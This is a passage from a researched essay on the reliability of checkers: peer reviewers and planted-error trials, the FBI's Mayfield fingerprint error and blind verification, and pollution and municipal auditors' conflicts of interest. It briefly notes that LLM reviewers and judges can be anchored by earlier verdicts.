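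Smith, who edited the BMJ when it ran its planted-error experiments, offers another explanation in *Peer review* (2006). He thinks journals are biased against negative studies because it is boring to read that a new treatment does not work. Boredom could make reviewers less likely to recommend publication, but it would hardly help them find twice as many errors, as they did in the experiment, so it is unlikely to be the full explanation.

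Mahoney's experiment comes closer to showing an effect of belief, because the results either fitted or contradicted the reviewers' theory. But people who hold a theory also find contrary results surprising, so the reviewers could have been reasoning sensibly from a mistaken theory. Sending both versions to reviewers from opposing schools would not settle this. If each side preferred the version that agreed with it, that would rule out a general preference for positive results, but each side could still have been reacting to surprise at the other version.

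A more direct test would point reviewers to a passage and ask whether it contains an error. For example, a table whose patient numbers do not add up to the stated total is wrong whatever the trial found. If reviewers were still more likely to accept the table in the positive version, they would be excusing the error, because they would not have had to search for it. If the difference disappeared, lower effort or a reasonable decision about where to look would be the better explanation. Recording the time reviewers spent on each version would show whether they had searched less.

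Even a reasonable inference can lead reviewers to put their effort in the wrong place. Doctors may adopt a treatment because of a positive trial, so an undetected error in a positive trial can do more harm than an error in a trial that changes nothing. Under the threshold formula at the start of this reference, greater potential harm justifies reporting less certain errors. But Emerson and colleagues' reviewers reported fewer errors in the positive version, which was more likely to change what doctors do.

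### Results and reputations in real decisions

Records of real submissions give weaker evidence of a bias towards positive results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed submitted manuscripts and found that those with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published as those with negative results (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high (0.87 to 1.96). This difference was not statistically significant, but the interval extends to nearly double the odds.

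Unlike Emerson and colleagues' experiment, this study counted publications, which depend on editors as well as reviewers, and did not measure how many errors reviewers found. Authors also choose what to submit. Smith notes that they often never write up negative studies, so the negative papers that reach a journal may be unusually good. Adjusting for measured quality removes only part of that problem. An experiment with two versions of one manuscript avoids it, but a single fabricated trial cannot show how much the bias varies by topic.

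The authors' reputation may also affect how reviewers read a paper. Smith describes an experiment by Peters and Ceci, who took 12 published psychology papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine for poor quality.

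Peters and Ceci saw this as bias against less prestigious institutions, but the experiment had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under prestigious names. A journal that rejected 80% of submissions at random would reject at least eight of nine papers 44% of the time. Real peer review is less random than that, but reviewers do disagree a great deal. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript was 0.34.

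Godlee and colleagues made a proper comparison by hiding the authors' identities from randomly chosen reviewers. This made no significant difference to the number of weaknesses that reviewers reported. Reviewers who did not know the authors' identities had about half the odds of recommending rejection, but the upper end of the confidence interval (0.3 to 1.0) was at or just below 1, the value for no effect.

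### What training achieved

Schroter and colleagues designed their experiment to test reviewer training. After the reviewers had assessed the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received the same material to study at home, and a control group received no training. The reviewers assessed the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later.

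| | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper, out of nine | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper, out of nine | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found at most one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did, and they still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. On the third paper, the differences between the groups were no longer significant after the team adjusted for reviewers' earlier performance and for multiple comparisons. The trained reviewers' averages rose slightly, but the untrained reviewers' rose more, which narrowed the gap. Practice may have helped, or the third paper's errors may have been easier to spot.

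The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right recommendation for these papers, but because the experiment included no sound paper, it cannot show whether training made reviewers better at telling good papers from bad or simply more willing to reject.

About half of the eligible reviewers agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued, so the averages for the later papers come from a somewhat better group. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Smith points out that most of the BMJ's volunteers had been reviewing for a long time,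 and that training might help beginners more.

### Statisticians and checklists

Adding a specialist reviewer has worked better than trying to improve a journal's existing reviewers. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned papers at a Spanish medical journal to four groups. Each paper went to two clinical reviewers. The first group had no additional measures, the second added a statistician as a reviewer, the third sent the clinical reviewers a letter suggesting a checklist, and the fourth used both the statistician and the letter.

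Two evaluators who did not know which group each paper was in scored it before and after review on 36 aspects of its reporting, for a total between 36 and 180. The 115 papers in the main analysis started at an average of 84.5. Review and revision without a statistician raised the score by about 4.6 points. Adding a statistician raised it by another 5.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7), roughly doubling the improvement. The largest gains were in the description of statistical methods, the clarity of the results and the study design.

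The letter about checklists added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. It only suggested some published guidelines, and the journal did not ask whether reviewers had used them. Later evidence is similar. Cochrane covers two studies with 421 manuscripts and concludes that emails reminding reviewers to check checklist items probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report them. Del Mar and Hoffmann cite a more promising trial in which the journal commissioned an additional review based on the guidelines, but they call its small benefit inconclusive. Assigning someone to apply a checklist may work better than reminding reviewers about it.

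Cobo and colleagues did not give any group an additional clinical reviewer for comparison, so some of the benefit of adding a statistician could have come from having an extra reader. They also measured how well the final papers reported their studies, not how many errors the reviewers found, and a paper can score higher by describing a weak method more clearly.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomised trials in medicine. Across two trials, adding a statistician to the review improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.98. If scores follow a bell curve, an average paper reviewed with a statistician would be better than about 72% of papers reviewed without one. Training did not improve the quality of reviews, checklists did not improve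 the final papers, and hiding the authors' names did not change the quality of reviews or the rejection rate.

### When reviewers have to sign

Bruce and colleagues found that telling reviewers their names would be revealed improved their reviews slightly, by 0.14 standard deviations, and made the reviewers less likely to recommend rejection (odds ratio 0.56). At that ratio, if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of the papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36%.

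An anonymous reviewer can recommend rejecting a powerful researcher's paper without consequences, but one who signs may fear retaliation. Aczel and colleagues regard this as the main argument against signed reviews, and expect the fear to be greater among junior researchers. Signing may also discourage careless or hostile rejections. Either effect could explain the lower rejection rate, and it is hard to tell which from these trials because they mostly used real submissions whose faults nobody had listed in advance.

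Godlee and colleagues knew which faults the paper contained, and found that asking reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to how many faults they reported. In the trials of training, the effect on reviewers' recommendations lasted longer than the effect on the number of errors they found. So if rejections rise or fall after a change in procedure, an editor cannot assume that reviewers have become better or worse at finding errors.

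### Reviewing the methods before the results exist

Smith describes an approach that directly addresses the bias towards welcome results, which none of these remedies does. *The Lancet* agreed to consider the plan for a study before the researchers carried it out. If the plan was sound and the researchers followed it, the journal would publish the findings whether they were positive or negative. Reviewers would therefore judge the method before there was a result to sway them. The drawback is extra work for reviewers, because most plans also need review to obtain funding. Reviewers would still have to check the finished paper for errors in the data and analysis, and by then they would know the outcome.

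AI reviewers could have the same bias, since language models learn from human writing, including judgements of research. The planted-error tests in *FLAWS* and at AAAI-26 did not compare positive and negative versions of the same paper, so they cannot show whether a model searches less thoroughly when the result is positive. Repeating Emerson and colleagues' experiment on a model would be cheap, since reviewing two versions each of 1,000 papers would cost less than $2,000 at the AAAI system's rate of less than $1 per review.

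The experiment could also separate the explanations more easily than one with human reviewers. Researchers could ask the model in one session which result it expects, then have it review the paper in another session with no memory of the first. They could give it the same amount of computation for both versions, or direct it to the altered passage. They could have it review the methods with the results removed, then add the results and see which objections it withdraws.

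## Fingerprint examiners who know the first verdict

One reviewer's verdict can sway the next reviewer, just as a paper's results can sway a referee who is judging its methods. In 2004, an innocent American lawyer spent two weeks in custody after four fingerprint examiners agreed on a false match. At least three of the examiners knew that someone had already declared a match.

### The match with Brandon Mayfield

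On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of the fingerprints on it to the FBI through Interpol. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006) investigated the FBI's work in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked the features of one print and searched databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The computer listed 20 candidates from the criminal file, and Green decided that the print came from the fourth, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager.

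FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory as a contractor, verified this one on 19 March. Michael Wieners, a unit chief, also agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI's examiners insisted they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent expert, agreed that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

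The two men's prints were unusually alike. Examiners compare the points where the ridges of a fingerprint end or split, and ten of these points had nearly the same arrangement in both prints. A database search makes a resemblance like this more likely because it picks the most similar prints from millions of people. Suppose one person in 50 million has a print this similar to the one on the bag. An examiner who compared the bag's print with a single innocent suspect's would almost never be misled, but a search of 47 million people would find at least one print this similar about 61% of the time.

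The FBI's examiners also made the resemblance seem stronger than it was. They counted at least 15 matching points, but five of these corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the examiners had reasoned backwards, reading features of Mayfield's clear print into ambiguous marks on the bag. The upper left part of the print on the bag did not fit Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed it to a separate touch, possibly by another finger or another person.

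### What the other examiners knew

Everyone who checked Green's work knew his verdict. Green did not know the candidate's name when he decided the fingerprints matched, and nobody in the laboratory learned that Mayfield was a Muslim until after Massey had verified the match.

| Examiner | Earlier verdicts he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Green | None | Declared the match |
| Massey | Green's | Verified it, without recording his reasons |
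| Wieners | Green's and Massey's | Reviewed their results without a complete examination of his own |
| Moses | The FBI's | Agreed with the FBI |

Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. Massey declined an interview, so the Office of the Inspector General could not establish whether Green's verdict had influenced him, but it found no compelling evidence that the verdict had. Massey did not depend on Green for assignments or promotions, and Moses made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. This argument rules out pressure, but not the influence of expectation. The court had asked Moses to review an FBI match, so he too could have expected to find one.

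Alternatively, the earlier verdicts may have made no difference, and the prints may have been similar enough to mislead anyone who used the same methods. In that case the examiners shared a blind spot, and adding more of them would have helped little, as with the AI reviewers discussed earlier. Either way, their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent matches would have been.

The count of approvals also left out at least two other FBI examiners who looked at the prints informally and noticed differences as well as similarities. One found the comparison too difficult for the time available. The other did not believe the upper left part came from a separate touch, and may have mentioned some concerns in passing. Even Wieners said this part had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Three of the five FBI examiners known to have looked at the prints had misgivings, but the laboratory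 reported a verified match.

Examiners very rarely refused to verify a match. Wieners had not had to settle a single disagreement of this kind since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. A later study suggests that this number is suspiciously low. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated only 89.1% of their matches, and most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive. If the FBI's verifiers had failed to confirm matches even half as often as these examiners failed to repeat them, 2,000 matches would have produced about 110 disagreements. Real cases may be easier than the test, and colleagues may have settled some disagreements informally, but the absence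 of any disagreements for Wieners to settle is hard to explain if verifiers were forming their own opinions.

The laboratory had its best chance to catch the error when the Spanish police disagreed. The Office of the Inspector General thinks the laboratory should have asked for their reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to a conclusion, but it did neither. By then the examiners knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, and the office concluded that these facts probably contributed to their failure to reconsider.

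### Experts who contradicted themselves

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) used Mayfield's case to test whether background information can change an expert's verdict. The researchers recruited five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. For each examiner, they found a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a definite match in a real case about five years earlier. Two other experts, who had no background information, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

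A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair and described it as the one that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints. One of the five declared a match again, three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide. Charlton, who ran a British police force's fingerprint laboratory, had been certain that nobody would change their mind, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

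Five people are too few to show how common this is. The 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who would change their verdict runs from 28% to 99%. The experiment also had no comparison group that re-examined old pairs without the story, so ordinary inconsistency could explain some of the changes, though it is unlikely to explain all of them. If each examiner had an 11% chance of changing a verdict, as in the retest after seven months, four or more of the five would do so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments. This assumes that Dror and colleagues' pairs were no harder and that the longer gap between verdicts made no difference.

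Dror and colleagues argue that the result would be serious even if a sample ten times as large contained no further changes, because four changes among 50 examiners would still be 8%. This is a good defence of the claim that context can change an expert's verdict, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary work. Verifiers rarely hear anything as persuasive as the story in the experiment, which described a famous error that the FBI had admitted. The story also pushed examiners towards a non-match, so the experiment did not test whether a colleague's verdict can lead them to accept a wrong match.

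### How often examiners are wrong

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the first large test of examiners' accuracy. In the test, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. The researchers, two of whom worked at the FBI Laboratory, knew which pairs came from the same finger. They chose prints of varied quality and made the comparisons resemble those that follow a search of a database of more than 58 million people.

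According to *False positives rare from fingerprint examiners* (2011), a news report on the study, the examiners declared only six wrong matches, a rate of about 0.1%. They made the opposite mistake much more often, wrongly excluding about 7.5% of true matches. A later test on palm prints, described in the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*, showed the same pattern, with 0.7% wrong matches and 9.5% wrong exclusions. Examiners seem to demand strong evidence before declaring a match, which makes sense if they consider it worse to implicate an innocent person than to lose a lead.

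Even a rate of 0.1% can add up in a database search. If the true source is not in the database and an examiner compares the print with 20 candidates, each with a 0.1% chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 2%. Most candidates are probably easier to rule out than the closest lookalike, so the real risk depends on how often a search finds a print as similar as Mayfield's, which six errors are too few to estimate.

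A fresh look seems to catch most wrong matches, whether it comes from a second examiner who does not know the first verdict or from the same examiner months later. About 23 examiners on average judged each pair, so the researchers could compare independent verdicts on the same prints. Other examiners' verdicts exposed all six wrong matches and most of the wrong exclusions. In a retest seven months later, examiners repeated none of the four wrong matches they saw again, though they repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. But the pool may have contained no pair as deceptive as Mayfield's and Daoud's, so the study does not show that a second examiner would have caught that error.

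A laboratory that asks for a second opinion only on matches also leaves mistaken exclusions unchecked, although they are more common than mistaken matches. Someone who is wrongly excluded may never come to the investigators' attention again.

### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know what the first one concluded. Hiding the first examiner's notes is not enough if the laboratory sends only matches for verification, because the request then reveals the verdict. After the Mayfield case, an FBI review team proposed adding decoy prints to the packages sent to verifiers. Up to 10% of packages would contain no match already declared by another examiner, and the non-matches would be challenging.

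Decoys also measure how many wrong matches a verifier catches, much as planted errors do for referees, but they take time. If a tenth of verifications are decoys, the verifier does ten examinations for every nine real ones, or 11% more work. Someone also has to find decoys that closely resemble the print, because easy ones would let a verifier spot the supposed match at a glance. A consultant to the Office of the Inspector General doubted that laboratories could find enough close decoys. The review team also wanted verifiers to record their reasoning in full, which the office expected to require more staff or fewer cases.

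The office thought the team's plan did not go far enough. The plan covered only one verification per report, so in a case with several matches the verifier would know that the others were not blind. The office recommended mixing non-matches into a small share of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. It also objected to treating a refusal as a conflict to resolve, because the first examiner or a supervisor might talk the verifier into agreeing, and suggested that new examiners start over instead.

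The FBI had new examiners, unaware of the original verdicts, recheck 16 earlier matches that came from database searches with digital images. They confirmed all 16. This is reassuring about those cases, but the sample is too small to reveal much about the error rate. Even if 5% of such matches were wrong, a sample of 16 would contain no wrong matches 44% of the time.

There is little direct evidence on how much hiding the first verdict improves verification. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, cite a study of firearms cases in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first verdict. At that ratio, if 2% of informed verifiers disagreed, about 9% of blind ones would. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. But nobody knew the right answers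 in these cases, so the additional disagreements could include correct matches that the blind examiners failed to confirm.

Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification worse than ineffective where it gives a false impression of independent agreement. They are right about the impression, but a verifier who knows the first verdict can still catch errors. The colleague who doubted the separate-touch explanation noticed the problem even though Green was proud of the match when he showed it. A rule requiring the colleague to finish the examination and record the result might have helped as much as hiding the verdict.

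### When context is evidence

Examiners need some context. The surface a print was left on and the method used to develop it can explain distortions. After the error, FBI officials argued that the positions of three prints on the bag would have shown that one hand left them in a single grasp, so the print attributed to Mayfield's left index finger would have come from a right middle finger. The Office of the Inspector General was not convinced, because the prints were some distance apart and the Spanish police inferred a single grasp only after matching two of them to Daoud. But where such an inference is sound, hiding the positions from an examiner would remove evidence.

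AI reviewers have the same need. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a language model flagged a wrong answer only after it saw three source passages, because the answer alone did not reveal the error.

The first verdict is evidence too, since examiners are usually right. A verifier who considers it may be right more often than one who does not, but less useful as a check. The invented figures below describe 100 difficult matches, ten of them wrong.

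| | Verifier who knows the verdict | Blind verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches rejected, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Correct matches approved, out of 90 | 89 | 81 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 91 | 89 |
| Share of approved matches that are wrong | 8.2% | 2.4% |

The informed verifier makes more correct decisions but lets through four times as many wrong matches. A court that hears both verdicts would also count the first one twice, once directly and once through its effect on the second. With the blind verifier, nine correct matches need another examination, but that is reasonable if the alternative is to arrest the wrong person.

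Laboratories can give examiners useful context but limit its influence by controlling when they see it. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a service that hides names and shows examiners the reference print only after they have analysed the mark from the crime scene. The service is also considering hiding the computer's similarity scores and shuffling the candidate prints. A verifier could likewise record a verdict before reading the first examiner's, so that any later change would be visible.

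Earlier verdicts can also sway language models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) had eight models score 20 texts with and without a low score that supposedly came from an earlier review. Seven of them gave lower scores when they saw it, though the effect was weakest on code reviews. In another test, GPT-4.1 classified messages that people had already labelled. Among 222 messages that an earlier model had got wrong, it corrected 21.6% when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. Of 167 other messages that it classified correctly on its own, it switched to a wrong label on 17 when shown that label. A warning to disregard the earlier verdict prevented the average loss of accuracy on these messages but did not reduce the effect in a separate test with numerical scores. The prompts also described the work as a revision and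 gave an attempt number, so the verdict may not explain the whole effect. The simplest precaution for developers is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt.

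## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and who pays them

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, unlike the fingerprint examiners, had a financial reason to report favorably. The factories they audited were their clients, and an auditor who reported a factory's pollution honestly risked losing its business. A polluting factory has little reason to want an accurate audit, because the report also goes to a regulator that can shut it down. Programmers who buy an AI reviewer, by contrast, usually want to hear about their bugs.

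Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution limits. Every year, each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

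Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers. The state's pollution control board thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

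### Readings just below the limit

To find out what the plants really emitted, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. They arrived unannounced, soon after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, the two sets of readings looked very different:

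| Plants that chose their own auditor | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The clustering of the auditors' readings below the limit would not alone have proved dishonesty. Plants might spend just enough on pollution control to pass, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. But the repeat readings did not cluster below the limit, as they would have in either case.

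Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. This may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain why almost three-quarters of readings fell in such a narrow band. The repeat measurements also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a number just under the limit has no reason to pay for a measurement that might show that the plant is much cleaner.

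Across all the pollutants, auditors reported 84.5% of readings as within the limit, but in the repeat measurements 55.7% were. Auditors therefore reported violations in 15.5% of readings, while the true share was 44.3%. If an unreported violation counts as a miss, their recall was at most 35%.

### A new system for half of the plants

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for two years and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

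- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would include.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

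The repeat readings served a similar purpose to DeepSeek's meta-verification, but they could also expose violations that an auditor had left out.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By the same calculation as before, the auditors' recall rose from at most 35% to at most 86%. Some false reporting remained, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

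Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the difference can't be merely due to the new system attracting more honest firms. The higher fee also probably didn't help by giving firms more money for their work, because they could have spent that money at any of their plants. When the researchers compared these firms' reports with the repeat readings, the improvement was similar to the overall one but no longer statistically significant.

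### Less pollution from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The repeat readings averaged 191 at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, and the limit is 30. After a fall of 43, a plant that started at that average would still be at almost five times the limit.

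This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from the board, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of the cases where it found a reading over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment, even if its auditor told the truth.

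The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the same plants had been caught violating the rules before.

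### What a false report is worth to the auditor

An example shows why an auditor might lie under the old system but tell the truth under the new one. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor spends about 26,000 rupees to travel to a plant and properly collect and analyse the samples. An auditor who files a false report can avoid that cost. Suppose that a plant rehires an auditor for the two further years the rules allow if the report is favourable, and drops the auditor if it is not. An auditor who measures nothing and reports favourably would then earn 48,000 rupees from the two extra fees.

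Suppose also that losing certification would cost the auditor 300,000 rupees in future income. Under the old system, each false report has a 1% chance of ending in decertification, so the expected loss is 3,000 rupees. If a fifth of plants are measured again and half of the false reports this exposes lead to decertification, the chance rises to 10% and the expected loss to 30,000 rupees. Accuracy pay adds a loss of 17,500 rupees, the difference between the highest and lowest fees.

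| System | Repeat business gained | Measuring cost saved | Expected loss of certification | Accuracy pay lost | Net gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 48,000 | 26,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 71,000 |
| Repeat measurements only | 48,000 | 26,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 44,000 |
| Random assignment and fixed fee only | 0 | 26,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 23,000 |
| All three | 0 | 26,000 | 30,000 | 0 | −4,000 |
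| All three, with accuracy pay | 0 | 26,000 | 30,000 | 17,500 | −21,500 |

With these figures, neither repeat measurements nor random assignment alone makes honesty more profitable than lying. An auditor who can be rehired still gains by lying despite a real risk of detection, and a randomly assigned auditor whom nobody checks can keep the fee and skip the work. Together, the two changes make honesty slightly more profitable, but a bribe of just over 4,000 rupees would reverse that. Accuracy pay raises the bribe needed to more than 21,500 rupees.

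In general, lying pays if the chance of losing certification is below

(repeat business + measuring cost saved − accuracy pay lost) / cost of losing certification

This break-even chance is about 25% when the plant chooses the auditor, 9% when it does not, and 3% once accuracy pay is added. Removing the conflict of interest therefore reduces the checking a regulator has to do. But accuracy pay could not replace the threat of decertification in this example, because the 17,500 rupees at stake is less than the cost of measuring.

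### Which change did the work

The experiment could not measure how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received all the changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some of them to fail on their own, for the reasons in the example. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

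From the start of the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy, auditors in the new system reported about 0.22 standard deviations more pollution than those in the old one. So the other changes seem to have had an effect without accuracy pay. The gap then shrank at a rate that would have closed it by the end of the year. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat.

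Accuracy pay probably caused at least some of this jump, but other things changed too. The researchers had applied the pay formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how they would measure accuracy. Auditors saw how closely someone had been tracking their errors, which could have made them more careful even without a bonus. The researchers also drew new plant assignments for the auditors at the start of the year.

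Duflo and colleagues think reported pollution declined during the first year because plants became cleaner, which fits the lower pollution they measured later. But auditors could also have become more lenient once they found that inaccurate readings brought no penalty. The researchers estimated the trend from the auditors' own reports, which would show a decline in either case. Comparing those reports with the repeat readings at the same plants, season by season, would help distinguish the two explanations.

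Tentative evidence also suggests that checking had an effect of its own. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated some measurements at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked then reported more accurately at other plants in the old system, apparently because they realised that their work there might be checked too.

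### Accurate auditors whom plants chose

Credit ratings also seem to depend on who pays for them. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

However, some auditors in Gujarat were accurate even though the plants chose and paid them. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the reports of 17 such audit firms with repeat measurements. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, but the size of the error ranged from almost nothing to 1.5 standard deviations.

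Accuracy did not seem to hurt a firm's business. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th percentile, though with so few firms this difference was not statistically significant. Its clients were also about 22% less likely to face a costly penalty, such as closure or losing electricity, and that difference was significant.

The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired trusted auditors to show the regulator that they polluted little. The head of the pollution board said the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. Such plants have a reason to rehire an accurate auditor, so repeat business rewards honesty instead of punishing it. But this incentive works only for plants that expect a good result, and only if the regulator can tell which auditors are accurate, and it evidently did not keep most auditors honest.

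The board may also have gone easier on plants because they had trusted auditors, including plants that didn't deserve it. Plants with more accurate auditors received fewer penalties, and this link was about as strong when the researchers had assigned the auditor at random as when the plant had chosen one. The link also remained after the researchers adjusted for the pollution that the board had found at each plant before the study.

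### Auditors drawn at random in Italy

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment alone. Mayors and councils used to choose the professionals who audited their municipality's accounts. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when its current auditor's three-year term ended. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) reports that the share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. The share who had the same surname as a local politician fell from 7% to 1%.

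Municipalities then improved their net budget surplus by 8% and their debt repayments by 9% without cutting spending. Their revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mainly because they collected it on more of the property subject to it. Italian auditors both advise and check municipalities, so they can influence a budget before it is approved.

Vannutelli also found signs that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient. The reform had a larger effect where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for a second. It also worked better where the new auditor lived at least an hour away, which suggests that local ties had mattered too. But improvements were also larger with more expert auditors, so a random draw could do harm if it replaced an expert auditor with a less expert one.

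Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found the opposite effect on budgets. Reported surpluses fell, and more municipalities appeared to be in financial distress. They argue that this happened because the new auditors were less willing to hide bad news, not because the municipalities' finances had worsened.

Both results could follow from more honest auditing. Suppose a municipality runs a true deficit of €50 per resident, but a friendly auditor lets it report a surplus of €10. If a new auditor requires the true figure, the reported balance falls by €60. If the municipality then raises taxes by €80 per resident, it reports a surplus of €30, which is €20 more than under the old auditor. Whether reported balances rise or fall therefore doesn't show whether auditing has improved.

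Barone and colleagues looked for manipulated accounts using Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers begin with a 1, for example, and invented figures often depart from this pattern. The reform made no difference to this measure nationally. It brought the accounts closer to the expected pattern in central and southern Italy, but a result that appears in only part of a sample is weaker evidence.

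Vannutelli's method is more reliable for estimating the effect on budgets, because it compares municipalities that have just switched only with those that have not yet switched. Barone and colleagues' method can also use municipalities that switched earlier as a comparison group, which can distort the estimate if the reform's effects there are still developing. Neither study had an independent measure of the municipalities' true finances, whereas the Gujarat experiment had one for pollution.

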